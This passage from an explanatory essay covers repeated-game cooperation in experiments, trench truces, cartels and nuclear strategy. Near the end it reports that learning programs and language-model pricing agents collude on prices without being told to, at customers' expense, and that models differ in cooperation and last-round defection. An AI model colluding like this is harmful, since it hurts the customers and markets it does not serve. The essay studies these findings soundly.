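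Cooperation unravels slowly among people. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each subject learned and used the estimates to simulate much longer sessions. In simulated games that favoured cooperation, a good deal of it survived for a long time, though it kept declining. Agents that can play thousands of simulated matches before the first real one might reach the end of this process much sooner.

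### Sorting players by intelligence

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) tested whether intelligence itself affects cooperation. University students first took a Raven test, which involves completing visual patterns. Two days later they came back to play, mostly in groups whose members had all scored above the median or all below it. The students weren't told how the groups had been chosen, and almost none of them guessed.

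The payoffs were 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 48 for mutual cooperation, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting on a cooperator gained only 2 points, while a return to mutual defection lost 23 points a round. At δ = 0.75, cooperation was worthwhile if a player thought the chance of meeting a reciprocator was at least about 16%.

The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups started with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, the rate rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups but stayed near 40% in the lower-scoring groups. Participants in both gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in kindness.

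The higher scorers weren't cooperative in every game either. At δ = 0.5, cooperation was generally low in both groups, though it rose in one higher-scoring session. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, and even risk dominant, but it now required about 38% confidence that the other player would cooperate, up from before.

Proto and colleagues trace the gap at δ = 0.75 mainly to lower scorers defecting more often after a round in which both players had cooperated. They compare this to what psychologists call goal neglect, when someone knows a rule and can state it but fails to apply it at the right moment. A player who means to keep cooperating sees that 50 is more than 48 and takes the 2 extra points. Small differences in the rate of such lapses add up over a match. If each player lapses 5% of the time, a pair that starts out cooperating has a 74% chance of getting through a four-round match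 without a lapse, compared with 94% if each lapses 1% of the time. Since people judge the next partner by the last one, a lapse also damages later matches between people who had nothing to do with it.

After a partner defected, people in both groups nearly always defected in return. The higher scorers did so slightly more often, so they were not more forgiving. Their groups reliably cooperated and punished defection, as tit for tat does.

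To check the explanation, Proto and colleagues had other groups play two games in which breaking an agreement brings no immediate gain: a stag hunt and the battle of the sexes. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, so the fair solution is to take turns. Lower scorers needed longer to discover turn-taking, but once players had settled into a pattern in either game, lower scorers kept to it about as well as higher scorers. The difference in reliability appeared only in games where breaking an agreement brought an immediate gain.

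Many lower scorers also chose a poor strategy to begin with. Proto and colleagues estimate that in the last five matches at δ = 0.75, Always Defect made up 44% of play in the lower-scoring groups and under 5% in the higher-scoring ones. Given how the rest of their group played, these defectors would have earned 28% more with a strategy such as tit for tat. Part of the gap between the groups arose because higher scorers decided faster and so played more rounds in the session. When Proto and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of rounds, Always Defect made up 43% of play among lower scorers and 21% among higher scorers.

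Personality had weaker effects. Groups of more agreeable people cooperated about 10 percentage points more at the start, but the difference was small by the end. Groups of more conscientious people cooperated less, apparently because conscientious people are also cautious, and cooperating first is risky.

### Mixed groups

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022, *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*) later compared groups separated by intelligence with mixed groups in Heidelberg, using 214 subjects and the same game at δ = 0.75. The separated groups again started with similar cooperation rates and then diverged, but the lower-scoring groups also learned to cooperate, more slowly and less completely than the others. The persistent 40% cooperation rate in the first experiment may therefore be partly due to the particular people who took part.

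Over the first 20 matches, players in the lower-scoring groups earned about 5.6 points a round less than players in mixed groups, and players in the higher-scoring groups earned about 2.5 points more. Mixing therefore raised average earnings by roughly 1.5 points a round, but higher scorers earned less. After that, the higher-scoring groups no longer did significantly better than the mixed ones, while the lower-scoring groups still did worse.

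Higher scorers played more harshly in mixed groups than among themselves, in that they were less likely to cooperate again after a partner defected. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players sometimes make errors in carrying out their strategies. As these errors become more common in a population, forgiving strategies earn lower payoffs, and harsh strategies such as grim trigger and Always Defect spread. Their estimates of errors and strategies in the experiment fit the model.

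People seem to treat carelessness differently from bad luck. In a 2012 experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, the experimenters sometimes reversed a player's choice, and the players knew this. The players became more forgiving, perhaps because punishing a partner can't prevent errors that aren't the partner's fault. A highly reliable agent might reasonably be strict with a less reliable partner if it believes the partner could avoid mistakes by being more careful. If it is wrong, the partner would be punished for mistakes it can't help.

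### Telling players who is smarter

None of those subjects knew their partners' scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, showed some players their own Raven score and their partner's approximate score. The other players saw neither score. In the prisoner's dilemma, which 100 people played for 26 matches, disclosure reduced cooperation. By the tenth match, first-round cooperation was about 15 percentage points lower with disclosure. The gap then narrowed, and average earnings were similar with and without disclosure in the second half of the session.

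The drop was clearest among players who could see that they had outscored their partner. Their odds of opening with cooperation fell by more than three quarters, and their lower-scoring partners received the sucker's payoff more often. The higher scorers didn't earn significantly more as a result, and they eventually returned to cooperation.

The higher scorers' motive is hard to establish. They may have expected a weaker partner to defect, or they may have hoped to exploit one who would keep cooperating. In the final version of the study, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) favour the first explanation and describe the higher scorers as trusting their partners less. The lower scorers may also have reacted. The estimated effect on them was also a large fall in cooperation over the whole session, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. With three sessions in each condition,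 the experiment could easily have missed a real change.

Other groups played the battle of the sexes. When one player would get 48 points and the other 25, knowing their advantage made higher scorers more likely to insist on the outcome they preferred. When the split was more unequal, at 48 to 12, it made them more likely to let the lower scorer have the larger share.

### Will people give in to extortion?

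In theory, the opponent of an extortionate strategy earns most by cooperating every time. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people do so. Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against either an extortionate or a generous computer program, without being told that their opponent was a program.

The game used the usual payoffs, in tenths of a euro. The toughest program was set to take three times the student's gain. A student who always cooperated with it could expect about €0.19 a round, while the program would earn €0.37. The students actually earned about €0.13 and the program €0.19. The program outscored every student it played, but it earned less than the most generous program, which made €0.24 while its partners made about €0.28.

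The students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and in 68% against the generous ones. A third of those facing extortion refused to cooperate at all in the last ten rounds. Against the toughest program, a student who cut their cooperation rate by 10 percentage points lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents, so refusing to cooperate punished the program at the student's own expense. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

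The students might also not have learned within 60 rounds that cooperating would earn them more. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) separated the explanations by varying the length of the match and whether people knew that they were playing a computer. They used the toughest and the most generous of the same programs, and 256 subjects. Extortion earned more than generosity only when people played 500 rounds and knew that they were playing a computer, averaging 2.94 points a round against 2.26 for generosity. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. By the final 60 rounds, the program was averaging 3.13 points a round, more than it could have earned from steady mutual cooperation.

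People who thought they might be facing another person kept resisting extortion even over 500 rounds, and generosity earned more. So the earlier result depends heavily on resentment or the hope of changing the other player's mind, and people have little reason to resent a program or hope to change its behavior. This fits the theory that an extortioner gains by being impossible to influence. The subjects faced a fixed program with no interests of its own, so the experiment does not establish that people will give in to any AI system. They would have a reason to hold out against an AI agent that bargained for a company and could change its terms if they refused.

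D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that some subjects also tried extortion themselves, but succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation.

### Bonuses for winning and power over a partner

Extortion becomes more attractive when players are rewarded for finishing ahead. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), 51 pairs of students played 49 rounds for the same payoffs in euros. In some pairs, one randomly chosen player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner. In others, either player could win the bonus, and the remaining pairs played without one.

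Players cooperated in 55% of rounds without the bonus and in 35% with it, whether one player or both could win it. Average earnings from the game fell from about €0.23 a round to €0.19. When only one player in a pair could win the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players did. Their partners often defected in protest, but the players who came out ahead did not become more cooperative in response. Players lost about €2 each in earnings over 49 rounds, so a €10 bonus easily made up for the loss.

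Becks and Milinski classified players as extortioners partly because they finished well ahead, and they acknowledge that the players' behaviour only roughly matched the mathematical definition. The effect of the bonus on cooperation doesn't depend on that classification. These students had a good reason to ignore Axelrod's advice against comparing scores, as does a company in a market where only the leader makes a profit.

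Power has a similar effect. In Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski's (2016) *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could replace a partner, but the partners could not replace that member. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 used extortion. These 13 cooperated in 37% of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59%. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1, while powerful players who did not extort earned 22.1.

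Students facing Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski's programs could make extortion unprofitable by refusing to cooperate. A partner who can be replaced has much less bargaining power, since the other player may respond to a refusal by switching to someone more compliant. Replacing a partner is a mild version of removing a rival, because the powerful player could continue the game with somebody else without having to win a fight.

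### Fighting before the balance shifts

A long future can also lead to conflict, as in the models where one side is growing stronger and can't promise to stay moderate. Dustin Tingley tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). His subjects bargained over how to divide a resource while their relative strength changed, and he varied how likely the bargaining was to continue. Outcomes were more wasteful when further rounds were more likely, which agrees with the theory and with McBride and Skaperdas's experiment.

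People also attack out of fear when they have nothing to gain. Nora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi studied this in 2013 with a preemptive strike game. Each of two players could press a button that cost the attacker a little money, cost the victim much more and left the victim unable to strike back. If neither pressed it, both kept all their money. People attacked far more often when the other player also had a button than when only they had one, so most of the attacks seem to have been defensive.

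Even a little suspicion can make such an attack worthwhile. Suppose a player loses 1 point by attacking and 10 by being attacked, and a player who acts now is sure to be first. That player does better to attack if the chance of being attacked is above 10%. The other player can make the same calculation, so each has reason to raise their estimate of the chance of being attacked.

### Students, small stakes and far more capable agents

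The players in these experiments differed in ability only within the ordinary human range. In Heidelberg, their estimated IQs ran from 76 to 127. Extending the trend to far more capable agents assumes that its cause would stay the same, and there are reasons to doubt that it would.

In Proto and colleagues' games, a careful player had almost nothing to gain by defecting. Each point in Heidelberg was worth €0.004, so a player gained less than one cent by defecting against a cooperator, while a single round of mutual defection afterwards cost about nine cents. Most defections were mistakes, so players who made fewer mistakes cooperated more. If the gain from defecting were large enough to outweigh the later losses, a more capable player would recognise this more reliably and defect more often. The intelligence experiments didn't test such a game. The closest case was δ = 0.5, where cooperation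 could still have been profitable but higher scorers mostly failed to establish it.

Small stakes matter less for the results on people's doubts about their partners. People cooperated less as the basin of attraction of Always Defect grew, and that relationship depends on the ratios between payoffs, not their size in euros. More capable agents might form more accurate beliefs about each other, but they would still have to worry about a partner they couldn't predict. It is less clear whether they would share people's willingness to give up earnings for fairness. If they didn't, they might give in to a committed extortioner as readily as people eventually did when they knew the extortioner was a computer.

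The students also depended on each other in a way that powerful agents might not. A higher scorer in a mixed group could earn a steady 48 points a round only if a lower scorer cooperated too, so it was worth teaching the lower scorer to cooperate. Players in these repeated prisoner's dilemmas could not get rid of someone who retaliated, except in the experiment on replacing partners. Nearly half of the players who were given that power used it to take more than their share.

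## The historical record: armies, cartels and nuclear powers

Armies, large firms and states have far more at stake than the students in these experiments did, and some of them can destroy or replace a rival. Their history is harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody fixed the payoffs in advance or changed one condition at a time.

### Truces between the trenches

After the Western Front settled into fixed lines in late 1914, soldiers on both sides often avoided harming each other between major battles, a practice they called "live and let live". The British sociologist Tony Ashworth documented it in 1980 from letters, diaries and memoirs covering nearly all the 57 British divisions. The truces lasted anywhere from minutes to months, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*.

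In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod used Ashworth's evidence to argue that the soldiers were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players in his account are battalions of about 1,000 men, which could shoot to kill or shoot to miss. Axelrod reasoned that shooting to kill was better in the short run whatever the other side did, because it weakened a unit that the battalion might have to fight in the next major battle. But both battalions preferred a quiet sector to one where they suffered equal losses, and they faced each other for long periods, so each could retaliate.

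Commanders punished open truces, so most arrangements had to be unspoken. Restraint often began by accident, when both sides were fetching their rations or when heavy rain made fighting impractical, and it sometimes continued afterwards. Soldiers understood that if they shelled the enemy's ration wagons, they would soon lose their own rations.

The soldiers also deliberately showed that they could retaliate. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it. One British gun fired at the same target at seven every evening, so reliably that some Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. This firing looked aggressive to headquarters but harmed nobody who knew the routine.

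Real attacks often brought two or three times as much fire in return. If both sides had always answered three for one, one grenade would have led to three, then nine, then 27. Axelrod suggests that these exchanges died down because the side that started one might accept the heavier reply without escalating further, and because many shots missed. Such exchanges resemble the limited punishments in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof more than tit for tat, which would have kept the retaliation going.

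Army organisation created two difficulties for the truces. Battalions changed places about every eight days, so departing soldiers explained the local understandings to their replacements, and the truces continued after they left. Artillery crews were a harder problem, because enemy infantry could hardly reach them and they had less to lose from renewed fighting. Infantrymen gave the artillery's forward observers food and asked them not to start trouble. When enemy guns opened fire, infantrymen asked the artillery on their side to shell the enemy's infantry, who would then press their own gunners to stop.

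### How headquarters ended the truces

Generals on both sides wanted constant aggression. Allied commanders expected equal losses to exhaust Germany first, so they saw progress in exchanges of casualties that seemed pointless to the soldiers. But the generals couldn't tell from a distance whether a soldier was aiming to hit. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no-man's-land.

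Raids solved this problem for headquarters. Between 10 and 200 men attacked an enemy trench with orders to kill or capture the soldiers in it. A battalion could not fake a raid, because it would have prisoners to show if the raid succeeded and casualties if it failed. Headquarters could also order raids in retaliation and set their size, so reprisals no longer died down by themselves. Axelrod thinks the British command ended the truces without realising it, since it had introduced raids mainly to show the French that it was doing its share.

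A more powerful third party had taken away the battalions' choice. They were no less patient than before, and neither had found a way to escape retaliation. Reciprocity between two players offers little protection against a third party who can give both of them orders and check that they obey.

### Did the soldiers face a prisoner's dilemma?

The statistician Andrew Gelman rejects Axelrod's account of the payoffs. In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), he argues that holding fire made soldiers safer immediately, because shooting made a soldier a target. If so, cooperation did not depend on the threat of later retaliation. On the website Good Authority, he adds that commanders had to manipulate the situation to make soldiers shoot, and that the political scientist Joanne Gowa had raised the same objection in 1986.

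Suppose shooting at a restrained enemy were worth 2 points instead of 5, with the other payoffs as usual. Two restrained units would then have no reason to shoot, even if they would never meet again. In a prisoner's dilemma, a battalion leaving the sector for good would do better to open fire before it left. Evidence of how departing units behaved would therefore help decide between the two accounts.

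The letters Axelrod quotes give some support to his view, because soldiers who spared ration wagons did so for fear of retaliation. Gelman's point is more convincing for an individual rifleman. Weakening the enemy might help the whole battalion, but the man who fired took the risk himself.

Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, object that the model leaves out most of what needs explaining. Ashworth estimated that truces held only about a quarter of the time. They were overwhelmingly between ordinary units, while elite units kept fighting, and most of the front had no truce even before raids became common. The repeated game allows both war and restraint, so it can't explain why one sector was quiet and the next was not. Ashworth's account of the units' different roles and attitudes explains this better.

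Breaches of the truces are also hard to explain by tit for tat. Seiyama (2018) points out in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?* that two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes should never attack each other. Yet occasional attacks and contained reprisals were part of the system. This counts against tit for tat more than against reciprocity in general, because models with errors or poor information predict some retaliation. The trenches are good evidence that enemies can use reciprocity to limit violence, but Ashworth's estimate suggests that they usually didn't.

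### How long cartels last

Each firm in a price-fixing cartel can gain by secretly undercutting the others, and no court will enforce their agreement, which today is usually illegal. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, give a simple condition for cooperation. Suppose n equal firms share a monopoly profit, and a firm that cheats takes the whole profit once, after which competition leaves nobody with any. Cheating doesn't pay if

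δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.9 for ten and 0.98 for fifty, so large cartels should be fragile. The evidence is mixed. In one sample of American prosecutions, 52% of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. Large cartels often relied on a trade association, which could help organise the agreement and track each firm's sales. Prosecutors may also have caught more of the large cartels that had an association than of those that didn't.

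In the broad samples that Levenstein and Suslow survey, average cartel duration ranges from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, but the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown. A later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), examines 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or Europe since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7.

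The later study also tested whether patience matters. Cartels were more likely to break up when a member was close to bankruptcy and so had less reason to protect future profits. A firm's own chances of survival apparently mattered more than market interest rates, since changes in those rates had no detectable effect on otherwise stable cartels.

### Cheating, bargaining and entry

Cartels can fail because a member cheats, because the members can't agree on new terms, or because an outsider enters the market. Only cheating is defection in the sense of the prisoner's dilemma. Levenstein and Suslow's survey includes case studies of 19 industries, with 50 separate periods of collusion, which distinguish these causes:

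| What ended the period of collusion | Share of the 50 periods |
|---|---|
| New firms entering | Just over a third |
| Failure to agree on terms | About a quarter |
| War | 15% |
| Legal action | Just over 10% |
| Cheating | Under 10% |

In some broader samples, cheating and open disagreements over terms together account for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns, so these higher figures don't show that cheating alone played a larger role. When demand or costs change, a cartel has to divide its profits again, and members may fight a price war to get a larger share even if nobody has broken the old agreement. This supports Fearon's argument that parties who could enforce a bargain may still struggle to agree on one.

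Reciprocity among a cartel's members can't solve the problem of entry, because the newcomer never joined the agreement. Chinese producers of vitamin B6 raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the existing cartel gave up soon afterwards. Members of some cartels instead cooperate to try to force entrants out. In a study of British merchant shipping cartels, a typical price war against an entrant lasted three months and halved prices on the entrant's routes. Of the 81 more recent cartels, 36% tried to exclude outsiders, with methods that included buying up entrants and refusing to license technology.

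In the same sample, only six cartels ended mainly through cheating, but this figure may understate defection. Almost 80% ended with antitrust intervention, sometimes because a member had confessed in return for amnesty. Under American and European rules, the first firm to come forward can escape government fines while its partners still have to pay. Each member therefore has a reason to confess before another does, much as a state with a first-strike advantage has a reason to attack first.

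While under investigation for fixing vitamin prices, the French company Rhône-Poulenc chose which of its other cartels to reveal. It revealed one in methionine, an animal feed additive, that a large producer had refused to join and that had largely stopped affecting prices. It did not mention a two-member cartel that controlled the whole world market for another chemical, methylglucamine. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that an investigation may be the immediate cause of a cartel's breakup, but the decision to confess still depends on expected profits.

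A wartime case from the bromine industry shows the importance of retaliation. The American company Dow had agreed to leave some markets to German producers. Once it was clear that the war prevented the Germans from exporting, and therefore from punishing Dow, Dow began selling in those markets.

Only 19% of the 81 successful cartels carried out punishments, and those that did were more likely to break up. A third had rules for compensating members whose sales fell short, and these were less likely to break up. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a firm that had sold well over its quota had to buy vitamins from the others at the end of the year. Punishment may not have caused the breakups, since an unstable cartel has more violations to punish. But the pattern suggests that good information and a way to settle differences help a cartel more than a readiness to start price wars.

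### The railway cartel

Price wars are hard to interpret because they can enforce an agreement or mark its failure. The best-known example comes from the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. American law did not yet ban such cartels, and the committee collected weekly figures on prices and shipments.

In a 1983 study, the economist Robert Porter analysed these figures for 1880 to 1886 and found that the railways switched between cooperation and price wars. Other things being equal, prices were about 66% higher in cooperative weeks, and shipments were about a third lower. Porter's explanation follows the model he developed with Green, in which firms that can't see each other's actions need occasional price wars to deter cheating.

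Paul MacAvoy argued in 1965 that these railway cartels failed because members could not prevent cheating. Both explanations predict that prices will alternate between high and low, so Porter's evidence of switching can't show which is right. Two new railways also entered the market during the period, which could have started a fight over market share without any cheating.

Levenstein and Suslow count the committee as the least stable cartel in their case studies, with periods of cooperation averaging 1.7 years. They doubt that price wars are often a sign of success, because stable cartels usually found cheaper ways to handle suspected cheating. At the Sugar Institute, an association of American refiners, an accused firm could present evidence of its innocence. The bromine producers usually negotiated a payment from the offender. Such firms do need some way to deter cheating, as theory predicts,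 but they seem to use price wars when better methods have failed.

### The fear of Russia in 1914

States can sometimes destroy each other with one move, which cartel members and battalions could rarely do. The models of shifting power described earlier predict that a declining state may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

Germany in 1914 is a standard example. Russia was enlarging its army under a programme due to finish in 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border faster. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened the plan. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable, "and the sooner the better". The foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that in the spring of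 1914 Moltke had urged him to bring about a preventive war.

Powell's rule weighs the expected shift in power against the destruction from war. If German leaders were very patient and expected their chance of victory to fall from 50% to 30%, the rule implies that war was worthwhile only if they expected it to destroy less than about 17% of what was at stake. The actual war killed around ten million soldiers and brought down the German monarchy. The leaders might have expected a much less destructive war, but Moltke himself had warned years earlier that the next one would be long.

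Other explanations give less weight to Russian growth. The historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders were also seeking to dominate Europe. Other historians emphasise miscalculation, especially the hope that Britain would stay neutral or that Russia would let Austria-Hungary punish Serbia. Germany had passed up a better opportunity for war in 1905, when revolution and defeat by Japan had left Russia very weak. Fear of a rising rival probably made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but that fear alone doesn't explain why war came that year.

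### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. American leaders expected to lose this advantage eventually, and some people wanted to exploit it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy, but the United States did not attack.

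One explanation is that the advantage was much less decisive than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, and few aircraft able to carry them. In May 1949 American officers secretly reviewed a possible atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it might kill 2.7 million people and reduce industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but they did not expect it to force a surrender or prevent the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate against America's allies even without atomic bombs. Unlike German commanders in 1914, who had a plan that promised a quick victory over France, American commanders had no comparable plan for defeating the Soviet Union.

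American leaders also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Many officials believed the West would grow relatively stronger, because Western Europe was recovering and Soviet power might weaken if the United States contained it. A state with that expectation has little reason to fight early.

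Moral objections provide another explanation. In 1950 NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy, described preventive war as generally unacceptable to Americans. It also stated that an atomic attack probably wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender, so it doesn't show whether the moral or the practical objection mattered more.

By 1953, after its nuclear monopoly had ended, the United States had more than 1,000 bombs. The Soviet Union had far fewer and little ability to deliver them to American cities. President Eisenhower wondered privately that year whether the country might have a duty to start a war before the balance grew worse, but he publicly rejected preventive war in 1954. A shortage of bombs therefore cannot fully explain American restraint. The likely destruction of Western Europe, the difficulty of occupying a defeated Soviet Union and the moral objections all remained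 good reasons not to attack.

Both countries later made their forces much harder to destroy. In 1959 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that an enemy might wipe out bombers and missiles at known bases before they could be used. The United States began deploying nuclear missiles on submarines in 1960, and the Soviet Union built a comparable force later in the decade. In the elimination model, these submarines bring the chance of a successful surprise attack close to zero and add a large loss for the attacker.

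Secure retaliation also makes the repeated game less relevant to a decision on all-out attack. If the victim can strike back within hours, attacking is a mistake even for a state that cares nothing about later decades. The long nuclear peace is therefore better evidence that secure retaliation prevents attacks than that trust or patience does. States have sometimes attacked preventively when the target could not retaliate on that scale, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

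Reciprocity may matter more in crises that have not yet become wars. The political scientist Paul Huth studied 58 attempts between 1885 and 1983 to deter an immediate military threat. According to Axelrod's memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, matching the potential attacker's preparations raised the probability of success by 33% compared with doing less or more.

### Missing payoffs and missing players

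Historians have to infer payoffs from what people wrote and did, whereas experimenters choose them. This inference can become circular, since almost any peace can look like successful reciprocity if we assume that each side would otherwise have gained by attacking. That assumption is disputed in the case of the trenches, where Axelrod and Gelman used the same historical study and reached opposite conclusions about a soldier's short-term interest.

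Researchers also choose which cases to study. Axelrod writes in his memoir that he picked the trenches from a huge number of possible events to illustrate his theory, and had not expected the example to convince people. For cartels, prosecutors do much of the selecting. Most published estimates suggest that authorities discover 10% to 33% of cartels, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*.

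This can distort the averages in either direction. If authorities caught 10% of surviving cartels each year, they would catch 10% of those that would otherwise last one year and 65% of those that would otherwise last ten, so convicted cartels would be unusually durable. But conviction also ends some cartels that would have lasted longer.

The most serious gap in the record concerns players who were eliminated. Levenstein and Suslow mention the Canadian oil industry, where firms failed to sustain collusion and the industry then consolidated. Firms that have merged or closed produce no further record of cooperation or retaliation, so a sample of long relationships will contain too few cases in which one player removed another early. The same problem affects any attempt to estimate the risk of nuclear attack from decades without one, because a large enough nuclear war could have destroyed the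 records and the people who would study them.

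## Experiments with learning algorithms and language models

Software can fix prices without anyone intending it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had programs set prices in a simulated market by Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. A Q-learning program estimates how profitable each price is in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and revises its estimates based on the results.

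The programs learned to charge more than competing firms normally would, even though they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. They kept prices high by punishing undercutting for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation, much like the players in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof. This also happened when the firms had different costs or faced different demand, when the number of firms changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

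Cooperation of this kind harms customers, who pay the higher prices but are not players in the game, so a regulator would want the firms to defect. Some methods that work on human cartels may not help. For example, offering amnesty to the first firm to confess is useless if no firm knows that it is colluding.

### Language models as price setters

Unlike a Q-learning program, which starts with no information about markets, a language model has already learned a good deal about business from its training text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models quickly arrived at high prices without being instructed to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected prices. Avoiding price wars was one reason the agents kept prices high, so the prospect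 of retaliation seems to have influenced them.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for algorithms pushing prices above the competitive level without any human plan to collude. Algorithms can also collude by dividing a market among themselves, as language models did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when they chose how much of several products to sell.

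### When a learning program chooses to cooperate

In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (2024), Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues tested whether a program that learns to maximise its own earnings would cooperate where theory predicts. They recorded how people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma online. Then they built one program that imitated those people and another that learned by trial and error to maximise its earnings against the imitator.

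With the experiment's payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.375, but it is risk dominant only from about 0.58. By the basin formula, a player should cooperate only if it is at least 92% sure of meeting a reciprocator at δ = 0.4, 56% at 0.55 and 14% at 0.85, the three values tested. The learning program always opened with cooperation at 0.85 and never at the two lower values, although nobody had programmed the theory into it. It therefore didn't start cooperating as soon as cooperation became an equilibrium, but three values are too few to determine exactly where it would switch.

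Blonski and colleagues also had people play against the programs and told each person what kind of partner they had. People cooperated most with other people, less with the imitator and least with the program that maximised its earnings. The imitator copied human play as closely as possible, so people apparently cooperated less just because they knew their partner was a machine. The program's earnings went to nobody, which may have been part of the reason.

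### Similar skill, very different cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison of language models. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. The games included versions of the prisoner's dilemma, auctions, bargaining problems and games in which players gain by matching each other's choices. He labelled the options in the prompts with neutral letters instead of "cooperate" and "defect".

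The models were fairly similar in skill. Their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and their scores for strategic depth (how well a player reasons about other players' reasoning) ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperation also moved in opposite directions at different companies:

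| Models, from older to newer | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.4, a larger model | 48.4% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
| Anthropic: two versions of the small Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.3%, 39.8% |
| Anthropic: four larger Claude models | 69.0% to 71.5% |

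Affonso describes a 33-fold fall in cooperation among OpenAI's models, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation fell eightfold. GPT-5.4 cooperated nearly as often as GPT-4o Mini, so the company's models did not all become less cooperative.

Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Affonso concludes that training largely determines how cooperative a model is, but he could not observe the training, so he can't say which part of it matters.

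The models did not all face the same opponents, which weakens the comparison. Nine leading models played only against scripted strategies such as tit for tat, with one match per combination, while the other sixteen also played each other. How often a model that reciprocates cooperates depends on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2.1% of rounds even after its opponent had cooperated, so different opponents can't explain the gap between those two models.

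### What models do in the last round

Most of Affonso's games had a known length of ten rounds. In the tenth round nobody can retaliate, and people usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in about 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than 54% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

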